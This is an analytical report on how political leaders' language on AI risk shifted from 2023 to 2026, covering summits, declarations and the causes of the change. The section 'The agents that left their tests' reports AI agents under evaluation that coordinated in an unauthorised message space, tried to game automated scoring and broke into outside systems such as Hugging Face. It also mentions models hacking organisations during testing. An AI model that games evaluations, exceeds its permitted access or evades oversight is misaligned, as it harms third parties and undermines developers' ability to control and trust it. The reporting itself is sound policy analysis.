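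Trump presented the plan in Washington the same day and said America would win the AI race. Two months later, he told the UN General Assembly that AI could be one of the greatest things ever but could also be dangerous, and proposed using it to help enforce the treaty against biological weapons. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a national policy of light regulation.

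Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson called in June 2025 for a pause in applying the EU's AI Act because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The European Commission refused that summer, but on 19 November it proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but some could be delayed until December 2027 and others until August 2028.

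The Commission did not change the duties for makers of the largest models, which had begun in August 2025, so the delay made little difference to someone worried about loss of control. France, Germany and Italy had wanted roughly the opposite in 2023, accepting regulation of AI's uses but opposing binding rules for models. The delay did show, however, that the Commission was willing to move the law's deadlines when businesses complained.

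Keir Starmer's government in Britain also continued to prioritise growth. In December 2025, the AI Security Institute published its first survey of frontier AI. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the survey put "evidence, not speculation" at the heart of the government's thinking so that Britain could unlock AI's "benefits for growth", according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

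India named its February 2026 meeting in New Delhi the AI Impact Summit, so the key word in the summits' titles had gone from "safety" to "action" to "impact" in a little over two years. Narendra Modi contrasted people who see fear in AI with people who see good fortune in it, and put India in the second group. He also said that people should give AI an open sky but keep the command in their own hands. He compared this to satellite navigation, which suggests a route but leaves the driver to decide whether to take it. The comparison fits an AI agent less well than a chatbot that offers advice, because an agent carries out the steps itself.

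At the New Delhi summit, Emmanuel Macron described Europe as a safe place for innovation and investment, and talked about protecting children online. António Guterres warned against leaving AI's future to a handful of countries or a few billionaires, and asked for a $3 billion fund to help poorer countries build skills and computing capacity. Sam Altman made the plainest appeal for international oversight, suggesting that the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI. Guterres had suggested the same model in 2023. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

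Nearly 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the summit's declaration, including China, as well as the United States and Britain, which had refused to sign in Paris. The declaration referred to "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI but contained no binding duties, only voluntary initiatives. Governments with very different views could easily accept a text this general.

Even the governments that later led the call for control had similar priorities that spring. In the Norwegian government's *Canada Norway joint statement on AI* (2026), ministers from the two countries listed investment, wider use of AI and "reducing bureaucratic burdens", alongside an interest in frontier models with safety built into their design. Norway also joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on secure supply chains for AI and computer chips. According to the Norwegian government's *Norway Joins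 the Pax Silica Initiative*, Norway's trade minister, Cecilie Myrseth, spoke of value creation and economic security.

### The agents that left their tests

Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) describes in detail an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how good its models were at hacking. To see their full abilities, the company had left off some of the protections it uses in its public products. The AI agents were supposed to work separately and within set limits, but they began exchanging messages in an unauthorised shared space and got into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

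Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents had joined the message space and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scoring, and the researchers concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how that scoring worked. The agents divided up jobs that none could do alone, and some risked failing their own tasks to pass information to others.

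OpenAI stopped the tests on 19 July after a security alert, linked them to the Hugging Face attack the next day, and disclosed the link on 21 July. The investigators warned that they had examined only a limited period and had too much data to find everything the agents had done.

This resembles the start of the chain of events that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described in 2023. The developers wanted to measure a skill, the score only approximated that skill, and the agents pursued the score. This was not a full loss of control, because the investigators found no attempt to gain power and OpenAI could still shut the tests down. But these agents broke into another company's systems, whereas the earlier agent that looked for its coin in the wrong place had harmed nobody.

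The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during testing, according to AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026). On 16 September OpenAI announced a system for tracking and disclosing cases in which its models acted without authorisation, coordinated with other models or evaded oversight. It published six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour at the same time.

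In a letter published by the UK Parliament, a committee asked the government which incidents companies had to report and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face attack. The committee was also concerned that Matt Clifford, who had written Starmer's AI plan, had taken a global lobbying role.

### Company heads ask for a slower pace

On 11 September 2026, seven months after the Delhi summit, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said that his company and its rivals must slow down. In general terms, this was the request made in the pause letter, whereas the statement he had signed three years earlier did not mention speed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, reports that he also promised to give outside evaluators access to Anthropic's internal work and asked the US government for an antitrust waiver.

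The waiver matters because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back production. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to delay their next models, a court might treat the agreement as a cartel, however good their reasons. Amodei was asking for permission to discuss the kind of joint commitment the Future of Life Institute had wanted in 2023.

Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitments. Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops frontier models, also agreed. In July, 1,134 employees of AI laboratories had already signed a letter asking the American government to build the means to pace development. But Perspektif reported in late September that technology companies disagreed about slowing down for safety.

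Suspicion of the companies' motives returned too. Krasodomski's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) argued for taking Anthropic's warning seriously without using it as cover for "entrenching US labs" or escalating rivalry with Beijing. The antitrust waiver gives this objection some force, because letting three or four leading companies coordinate on safety could also help them keep smaller or foreign competitors behind. JD Vance had raised a similar suspicion in Paris, but used it to argue against safety rules altogether.

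In Britain, Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, wrote to the prime minister, Guterres and the head of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that the debate ranged "from the end of humanity to claims of 'marketing hype' pre-IPO" (before the companies sold shares to the public). He thought governments should act whichever side was right, and asked for a treaty on the "regulated and safe development of superintelligence", which he distinguished from a ban on innovation. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, a Cabinet Office spokesperson replied by praising Britain's AI Security Institute as the best-funded in the world.

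The campaign group PauseAI UK held what it called an emergency protest outside Downing Street on 16 September.

### A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, launched their appeal on 21 September, while leaders were gathering in New York for the UN General Assembly. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the signatories began with AI's potential to improve lives and strengthen economies. They then cited events from that summer, writing that capable AI systems had recently circumvented testing safeguards and gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems".

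They made three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
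3. UN member states should "explore creating an international institution", which could set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

Mandatory testing would go beyond the voluntary promises that companies made in Seoul. But the signatories addressed their request to companies, which cannot make tests mandatory for their competitors. Only governments can do that, and the signatories did not promise to pass such laws. A rule requiring tests before release also would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack that prompted the request, because the attack happened during pre-release tests. Independent evaluators with good access might have noticed the weak limits on the agents sooner.

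The proposed institution resembles the bodies Guterres had suggested in 2023, although it would have less power than the atomic agency at its strongest. Its power would be to call states to a meeting. A fact box in *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* (Eriksen, 2026), credited to the Norwegian news agency NTB, makes the plan sound tougher by saying the institution would summon states that exceed agreed limits. In the English text, the thresholds concern what AI can do, not whether a state has broken a rule.

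The signatories did not mention extinction. They attributed their most serious point about speed to "leading scientists and executives", who were warning that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. Guterres, von der Leyen and Sunak had relied on experts' authority in a similar way in 2023. But the leaders said in their own voice that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control." The Chinese government had asked for almost exactly this in the initiative it sent to Guterres in October 2023, but China did not join the Call.

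Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, repeated the point about control on social media and said that countries needed to find "practical ways to build common ground". Stubb emphasised different dangers in an interview with Politico, naming biological weapons, cyberattacks by AI agents and lethal attacks by AI-guided weapons. Two of these concern people using AI to do harm. So the signatories could agree on the word "control" while worrying about different things, as the governments at Bletchley had done with "catastrophic".

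#### Who signed, and who did not

The first list has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. Twelve are the prime ministers or chancellors of Norway, Finland, Australia, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, the Netherlands, Singapore and Spain. The presidents of Kenya and South Africa also lead their governments, and Kazakhstan's president holds executive power alongside a prime minister. Stubb and the presidents of Latvia and Moldova do not head their governments. Foreign ministers represented Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Von der Leyen signed for the Commission, three years after reading out the extinction statement and 19 months after her speech in Paris urging Europe to accelerate.

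Press reports gave different totals. AsiaOne counted 20 countries, which matches the first list. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission, perhaps because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The same article listed France among the absentees on 22 September, while other reports counted it as a supporter. Both were correct when published, because France joined on 23 September, according to Perspektif. By 25 September the Norwegian government's list had grown to 26 countries and the Commission, though Eriksen still wrote of 22 leaders on 28 September. About 30 countries had signed by 2 November, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026).

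The most important countries that had not signed were the United States and China, where most frontier models come from. Britain, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September either, and on 25 September Perspektif also listed Italy and Poland as missing. Britain's absence was the oddest, because it had hosted the first summit and had the best-known testing institute, and Burnham was saying that same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI.

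Some Norwegian academics criticized the appeal. Morten Goodwin, a professor of AI at the University of Agder, told Eriksen that it had no real power because Støre's signature did not determine what an American company developed. He also saw it as further evidence that Europe preferred regulating to innovating. Malcolm Langford, a law professor at the University of Oslo, called it a promise to want to make rules, and said there was no treaty, no obligation and no possibility of sanctions.

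Langford was right about the law, and Støre accepted that international control could not succeed without the United States and China. Still, the Call gave some evidence of what governments would accept. In New Delhi, leaders had agreed to a text with no specific demands. Seven months later, a smaller group, including Germany's chancellor, publicly supported compulsory testing and a possible international institution. Norway tried to build on this, and by early November it was pressing the European Union for concrete results.

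### The second Paris declaration

On 9 November, Macron's office published Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government called a declaration. It is easy to confuse with the Call for Control and the statement from the 2025 summit, but is separate from both. Its signatories cited the Call for Control among the efforts they were building on, along with the Seoul commitments and a UN Security Council meeting on AI held on 23 September.

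Companies signed the declaration alongside governments, which had not happened with the Call. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands), ten companies and four civil society organisations, including LawZero, which Bengio represented. The next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, making nine governments. It left out the civil society groups and the Japanese company Sakana AI, leaving nine companies.

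Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI were on both lists, as was Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI were on neither. Macron had persuaded two of the three best-known American laboratories to sign, but neither the United States nor China did.

The text opens much like the 2025 statement, describing AI as an "unprecedented" driver of economic, scientific and social progress, but then becomes far more specific. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with attention to cyberattacks, biological, chemical and nuclear dangers, and "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". The statement signed at the Grand Palais 21 months earlier covered none of these subjects, but 58 countries had signed it, far more than supported Macron's stronger new text.

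The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a common format, and to work on sharing information about serious cyber and "AI control" incidents. Governments would offer confidential channels to employees who wanted to report dangers. While preserving the benefits of open development, developers recognised the risk that users could strip the safeguards out of open models, which anyone can download and change.

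The developers' most concrete promise was to build mechanisms to shut down their models, "including during training and internal use". This covers the stage at which OpenAI's agents had escaped their limits, which the Call's request for testing before release does not clearly cover. But the Paris signatories did not promise to use the mechanisms, and they set no threshold for doing so. In Seoul, companies had at least undertaken not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a threshold.

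The commitment to outside evaluation is also loosely worded. Developers would support such evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, so a company could plausibly claim to be meeting the commitment already. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, complained that the text lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*).

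Burnham's government had now signed one of the two texts. On 12 November it agreed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), which covers computing power and defence as well as AI security and international governance.

### Burnham and the institute's letter

Burnham had become prime minister in July, the month of the Hugging Face attack. On 30 November he told the House of Commons Liaison Committee, which questions the prime minister on government policy, that AI could soon improve itself "without human direction" (Self, 2026, *Burnham*). Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors with little or no human involvement, and the successors do the same. Successors could arrive too quickly for people to examine each one and find anything that had gone wrong.

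He based the warning on a letter that Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the AI Security Institute's directors, had written to him the day before. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the letter's main points. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that recursive self-improvement without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months" because companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models. They also wrote that existing safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that they saw no reliable evidence that these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

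They concluded that AI might outpace people's efforts to supervise and control it unless something changed, but they remained "highly uncertain". Burnham included that uncertainty when he read the conclusion to the committee. His office left it out of the quotation it released to the press: the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point". He also told the committee that it was "not all doom" and that he did not want to be alarmist, much as Sunak had reassured his audience in 2023. Unlike Sunak, he did not treat loss of control as an unlikely extreme case.

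The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" that Burnham wanted countries to agree on:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents, so that governments and the public know about them.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
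- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third are familiar safeguards, close to what the Call's signatories had asked for. The fourth is an aim rather than a rule. The first is the most ambitious, and it is in tension with the letter. On the day he asked countries to agree that people should be able to correct AI systems, Burnham published advice that nobody could yet show how to guarantee this for much more capable models. He did not explain what should happen if a developer could not meet the standard.

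Burnham hoped to include the guardrails in a "Manchester Compact" when Britain chaired the G20 group of large economies in 2027. This gave him an advantage over Støre and Macron, because the United States, China and India all belong to the G20. But the leaders' summit was a year away, and he conceded that the world could not wait until November 2027. His office said the institute would publish proposed international standards before the G20's meeting in Miami. He also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and AI companies.

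| | Call for Control, 21 September | Paris declaration, 9 November | Burnham's proposal, 30 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 20 countries and the Commission at first; about 30 countries by November | Nine governments and nine companies on the Dutch list | Britain, which will seek G20 agreement in 2027 |
| Human control | AI must stay under human direction, oversight and control | Loss of control is a risk to evaluate | People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in |
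| Outside checks | Mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation | Independent evaluation, with qualifications | Independent experts check developers' risk management |
| International machinery | Explore a new institution | Shared evaluation methods and incident reporting | A compact, with standards from the AI Security Institute |

Burnham's domestic measures were mostly about cyberattacks. An attack the week before had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. He said there was evidence that AI had assisted it, and that Britain had suffered more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He ordered reviews, promised stricter reporting rules for essential services, and pointed to another £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI and strengthening cyber defences. These measures are useful protections against people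 who misuse AI, but they do less about systems that improve themselves, for which he relied on the institute's testing and on international agreement.

He also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair, to "unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely". Before speaking to Parliament he had questioned Amodei and Demis Hassabis about the pace of progress, and he planned to speak to Altman. Sunak had met the same three company heads in May 2023. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) highlighted the danger that self-improving AI could remove humans from the loop and Burnham's demand for urgent international agreement.

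Europeans were still debating competitiveness. The Straits Times reported a European Union envoy's warning that Europe had only 12 to 18 months to catch up in AI.

### Trump from September to November

Burnham's compact would need the agreement of Donald Trump, who at first dismissed the autumn's warnings. On 10 September, the day before Amodei's appeal, he rejected fears of extinction. On 13 September, he told reporters at his resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, that "whoever wins with AI wins" and that he wanted to keep America's lead over China. He blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that "won't happen". The next day he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*.

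Trump repeated this message at the UN General Assembly on 22 September, the day after Støre and Stubb published their Call. According to AsiaOne, he compared the safety warnings to those about climate change and refused to "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution". He also said that his administration would use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because the older name sounded fake. He used the new name as praise for the technology in general, although researchers use "superintelligence" for the kind of system that many of them fear most.

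On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", an AI task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*.

This change was smaller than it sounds. When Trump attacked the "negative forces" in Doonbeg, he had also said "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that". In September he denied that the risks were real, and by November he was talking about managing them. In both months he judged any measure by its effect on America's lead over China.

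On 19 November, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*. On 30 November, Burnham asked for international agreement on his guardrails.

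## What drove the change: the explanations tested

Ursula von der Leyen changed her message on AI twice without leaving office. In September 2023 she read out the extinction statement. In Paris in February 2025 she urged Europe to accelerate and to embrace "a way of life where AI is everywhere", according to Reuters' *Quotes from EU chief von der Leyen's AI speech at Paris summit*. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) reports that on 16 September 2026 she told the European Parliament that self-improving models posed growing dangers and that Europe should "pace the frontier". A change of leader cannot explain either change in her message, although it is the obvious explanation for the change in Britain and the United States.

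### New leaders and unchanged leaders

When a new leader speaks differently from the last one, circumstances have usually changed too, and it is hard to separate the two causes. Fifteen months passed between Rishi Sunak's speech at the Royal Society and Keir Starmer's launch of his growth plan, and nobody knows what Sunak would have said in January 2025. At the Seoul summit, six weeks before he lost the election, Sunak still argued for safety, but as a way to gain AI's benefits. Both men also wanted to understand AI before regulating it, so the election may have changed the tone of British speeches more than policy.

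The cause is clearer in the American case. The Republican platform had promised to revoke Joe Biden's AI order, and Donald Trump did so within hours of taking office, too soon for events during his presidency to have changed his mind. The election clearly caused that change, but it doesn't explain why Republicans had come to see the order as an obstacle.

A change of leader cannot explain von der Leyen's shift, but a change in her political situation could. Europeans elected a new Parliament in June 2024, and she needed its votes for a second term. She had also commissioned the Draghi report, so by 2025 she was carrying out a competitiveness programme she had asked for.

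Some of the apparent shift in what leaders said came from a change in who hosted the main AI summit. Emmanuel Macron had stressed competitiveness since June 2023, so his case cannot show why other leaders changed their position. But when the summit moved from Sunak's country to his, the most prominent speech on AI went from a warning to an investment pitch, and neither man had to change his mind for that to happen.

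French policy had changed before Macron's speeches drew much notice. Kraus (2025) points out in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that France had proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models about 18 months before it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. ChatGPT and Mistral AI both appeared between those two events.

### Was there a reversal at all?

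Opportunity language was already strong in 2023. In her address that year, just before turning to the "very real threats", von der Leyen said AI would "improve healthcare, boost productivity, address climate change". She also promised that Europe would do "whatever it takes" to keep its competitive edge. The governments at Bletchley welcomed efforts to promote "inclusive economic growth, sustainable development, and innovation" (quoted in *Ethics and Responsible AI Deployment*, 2023). That spring, Sunak's government had published an AI policy paper titled *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*.

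The G7's earlier statements suggest that 2023 was the exception. Kraus traces them back to 2016, when a joint declaration recognised the importance of AI research. A 2018 text described AI's potential to "help address some of our most pressing challenges". The G7 wrote a code of conduct covering biological threats and "self-replicating" models only after ChatGPT's release. In 2024 its documents mixed risks and benefits. The leaders' *Statement on AI for Prosperity*, from their June 2025 summit in Canada, does not contain the word "safety", and the main problems it raises are strain on power grids and exclusion from the technology.

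Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer studied the European Parliament's documents from 2020 to 2024. The Parliament's narratives about AI barely changed, even after ChatGPT came out, according to *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary from CAIS, Goldmann's research institute in Germany. Throughout, members presented AI as something that coordinated regulation could govern. This is good evidence that the politics of the AI Act did not shift with the news, but the study ends before the Paris summit and covers parliamentary documents rather than leaders' speeches.

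However, risk language did disappear from some texts. The Washington think tank CEPA compared the summit declarations and found that the Bletchley text repeats "risk" and "safety", while the New Delhi text of February 2026 uses neither word. Word counts can miss related language, such as the New Delhi text's mention of "potential security aspects", but these fit the closer reading of the Paris statement, in which governments named one risk, compared with several at Bletchley.

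So the claim of no reversal is half right. Leaders had been promoting AI all along, but they stopped warning about its risks. Some of the work on risk also continued with less publicity. *AI going rogue* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) notes that in October 2024 the European Commission appointed Yoshua Bengio to chair a working group on the code of practice for general-purpose models. Bengio was the best-known supporter of a pause in AI development, and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, told Europe to accelerate four months after his appointment.

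Two studies have measured political speech about AI more systematically. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Juliana Chueri and Petter Törnberg collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used word lists in many languages to find speeches that might concern AI. A language model then picked out the 5,317 that linked AI to work and labelled what each speaker feared, hoped for and proposed. The model and a human coder agreed on whether a speech was relevant in 97.8% of 538 test cases.

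Of the responses that members of parliament proposed, 55.2% supported adoption and investment, while 21.8% supported regulation or restriction. National competitiveness and innovation was the largest topic among the hopes they expressed, at 37.8%. These figures combine more than three years, so they show that parliaments favoured adoption but not whether that preference grew. They also concern jobs, and a member who wants to subsidise AI in factories may still fear losing control of the technology.

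The other study, *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026), covers 35 speeches and statements by African governments and the African Union from 2023 to 2026. The researchers sorted them by hand into three groups. One group, the "Development Champions", presents AI mainly as a source of growth and pays little attention to risk. These governments may never have had a warning phase. Neither study coded the speeches of heads of government for extinction risk or loss of control, so the evidence for a change in their language comes from reading the speeches one at a time.

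### Elections

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, attributes the shift to "a confluence of powerful technological, commercial, and political forces". That is probably true, but a mixture of causes can fit almost any outcome, so it is more useful to ask what we would expect to see from each cause on its own.

Much of the change in leaders' language came too early for elections to have been the main cause. France, Germany and Italy turned against binding rules for foundation models in November 2023, a year before Trump's victory, and none of the three had changed leader that year. Innovation was added alongside safety in the title of the leaders' session at Seoul while Biden and Sunak were still in office.

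Kraus nevertheless ranks Trump's influence as the main cause of the change, though not a sufficient one. His best evidence is that international efforts on AI lost their most powerful sponsor, the United States, after January 2025. Biden's officials had sponsored the first major UN General Assembly resolution on AI and had opened talks with China in Geneva. Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, said the G7 code was "built heavily upon" promises that companies had made to the White House. Other leaders also had a reason to avoid quarrelling with Trump over AI, because they had to negotiate tariffs and military aid with him.

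Some Republicans also regarded "AI safety" as a polite name for left-wing social policy. In April 2025, Senator Ted Cruz accused an AI policy group of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" that matched Biden-era censorship. Kamala Harris had defined AI safety broadly enough to include bias and disinformation, which made it easier for a successor who disliked those concerns to reject the warnings about human survival too.

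The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed the new policy as a break with Biden's "fundamentally fear-based" approach. The new policy did break with Biden's on safeguards, but the free-market think tank overstates the contrast, because Biden's order was also meant to attract talent and keep America ahead in AI.

Party ideology explains Britain's shift less well. Chueri and Törnberg found that conservative parties talk about AI mostly as an opportunity, while social democrats mention threat and opportunity about equally often. Replacing a Conservative prime minister with a Labour one should have brought more talk of danger, but Starmer emphasised opportunity. Chueri and Törnberg's comparison of governing and opposition parties may explain this better. Labour promised binding rules in opposition, then emphasised growth once it was responsible for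 the economy.

### Rivalry with the United States and China

Leaders who feel their countries are behind would be expected to talk most about speed, and in Europe they did. Kraus cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in 2025 and China about 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries. The 2023 joint paper by France, Germany and Italy was already about the "global race of AI". Draghi's report later put figures to the same worry, and DeepSeek's success caused similar concern in Washington.

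But rivalry was also fierce when leaders were repeating the extinction warning. Biden was restricting chip exports to China in the same weeks that Sunak was inviting China to Bletchley. Rivalry can explain the change only if it got worse, and some evidence suggests it did. In the autumn of 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to build AI that outperforms the best human minds at every task.

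A bigger difficulty is that rivalry can lead to either racing or restraint. Two powers that fear each other's weapons may race or negotiate limits, and the United States and the Soviet Union did both during the Cold War. Von der Leyen's 2026 speech shows how a weak position in the race can even favour restraint. She told Parliament that Europe did not need to develop the frontier technology to draw the greatest value from it, which Soares and Jahangir describe as a major shift from 2025. A politician who has stopped trying to win at the frontier loses little if everyone there goes more slowly. That would have been a good reason for restraint, though she did not give it.

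### Weak growth and the hunt for investment

Draghi traced Europe's gap with the United States back to 2000, so Europe's slow growth cannot by itself explain a change that took about a year. The amount of money in AI, however, did change. In June 2023, Mistral AI made news across Europe by raising €105 million. Twenty months later, Macron announced €109 billion in AI investment, and by mid-2025 OpenAI said its annual recurring revenue had passed $10 billion.

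A host seeking investment has an obvious reason not to open a summit with warnings of human extinction, and the timing closely fits this explanation. Trump announced Stargate three weeks before the Paris summit, which CEPA describes as a contest over who could pay for computing power. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, calls the summit a "successful fundraiser".

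Two facts count against weak growth as the cause. The American and Indian economies were growing faster than Europe's, yet Vance and Narendra Modi also put opportunity first. Leaders could also seek investment and still warn of danger, since Sunak had argued that a reputation for safety would attract companies to Britain. The economic case was also less settled than the speeches implied. CEPA notes that forecasters still disagreed in 2026 about how much AI spending had added to American growth. Leaders were competing for a promised boom, which could appeal to countries with strong or weak economies.

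### Company lobbying

Companies did have access to policymakers. By November 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, had counted 97 meetings about AI that year between senior European Commission officials and outsiders. Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. In the United States, the research group OpenSecrets counted more than 450 organisations that lobbied the federal government on AI in 2023, up from 158 the year before.

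Governments also took up some arguments that companies had made. In June 2023 *Time* magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had told European officials the previous year that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. The three governments made the same distinction in their joint paper, 14 months after OpenAI did. They may have reached it on their own, since the Commission had based its original proposal on how AI is used.

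The link between an AI company and a government is best documented in France. Kraus identifies Cédric O, a co-founder of Mistral AI, as a former secretary of state for digital affairs and a founding member of Macron's party. In 2023 O warned that the AI Act "could kill Mistral" if complying with it cost too much. Macron's government then took up much the same position, which Macron defended in public. Mistral had a clear interest, O had access to the government, and the government did what Mistral wanted. But Macron had been supporting start-ups since 2017, so he may have needed little persuading.

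The lobbying also succeeded only in part, since the final AI Act kept binding duties for the largest models. Later lobbying may have achieved more. The Commission later proposed to delay and simplify the Act, and Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory told Soares and Jahangir that it had "teamed up with the tech industry to deregulate the digital rulebook".

Business groups were open about what they wanted. Richards, the US Chamber of Commerce official who had welcomed the renaming of Britain's institute, called Vance's speech a "much-needed paradigm shift" and asked Congress for a single national strategy in place of varied state laws. He wrote three weeks after the speech, so his article shows approval of it rather than influence on it.

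The main weakness of this explanation is that companies were on both sides. Lobbying surged in 2023, the year leaders worried most, and the heads of the leading laboratories were among those warning of the risk. Sam Altman called for government licensing in the same year that documents showed his company resisting a high-risk label. Leaders also did not simply repeat what company heads said. When Dario Amodei called the Paris summit a missed opportunity, no government there changed its text.

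### Two years without a disaster

Nothing resembling the researchers' worst fears happened in 2023 or 2024, while hundreds of millions of people used AI for homework and office work. A warning that does not come true loses force, even if it was justified, and a politician who keeps repeating it begins to look foolish. According to the R Street Institute, *Wired* had called the Bletchley summit a "doom-obsessed mess".

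Ipsos surveys cited by Kraus found that optimism about AI products rose by ten percentage points in France and Germany between 2022 and 2024, and by four in the United States. Familiarity with AI may well have made leaders less worried too, but this is hard to prove because politicians seldom say that they have stopped worrying.

The explanation accounts better for the slow fading of the warnings than for their start or the first moves against them. There had been no disaster in the spring of 2023 either, yet leaders took up the warning within two weeks of the extinction statement. The three governments' opposition to rules for foundation models came only two or three weeks after Bletchley, too soon for the continued absence of a disaster to have changed anyone's mind.

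### The hosts and their advisers

Each summit host chose the theme and the guests and wrote the first draft of the text. If that mattered more than any change of opinion, similar governments should have signed different texts for different hosts at about the same time. They did so in December 2023, when ministers of the Global Partnership on AI, whose 29 members included many of the Bletchley governments, met in New Delhi six weeks after the Bletchley summit. *AI Safety* (2024) compares the Delhi declaration with the Bletchley one and finds it "more pro-innovation", with wording that implied some compromise on safety might be necessary. The Partnership was a different kind of forum with broader aims, but the contrast still suggests that many governments would sign a text emphasising either safety or innovation.

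Hosts did not control everything either. *Ethics and Responsible AI Deployment* reports that some British officials had hoped other governments would strengthen Britain's taskforce so that it could test models from around the world. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, instead used the summit to announce a separate American institute.

The French preparations show how early a host's choices could settle the outcome. In the spring of 2024, French officials told researchers at CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics. Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft of the Paris statement dated 30 January 2025. The draft already barely mentioned risks, and American officials looked unlikely to sign it. Vance spoke on 11 February, so his speech cannot be the reason the draft barely mentioned risks. The French might have been trying to please Trump in advance, but then they would more likely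 have started by cutting "inclusive" and "sustainable" from the title.

The lobbying and choice-of-host explanations overlap in France, because people with a stake in French AI helped form the views of the government that set the summit's agenda. In September 2023 the government appointed an expert committee that included Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI, Cédric O and Yann LeCun, who had not signed the extinction statement. The committee recommended public investment of about €5 billion a year for five years. Anne Bouverot, one of its two chairs, later became Macron's special envoy for the summit. However, the committee also included academics and a trade unionist, and its advice matched what Macron already believed.

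The British government's message changed even though the same adviser, Matt Clifford, worked on both Sunak's summit and Starmer's growth plan. He could believe in both without contradiction, but his two jobs suggest that, at least in Britain, what the prime minister asked for mattered more than the adviser's outlook.

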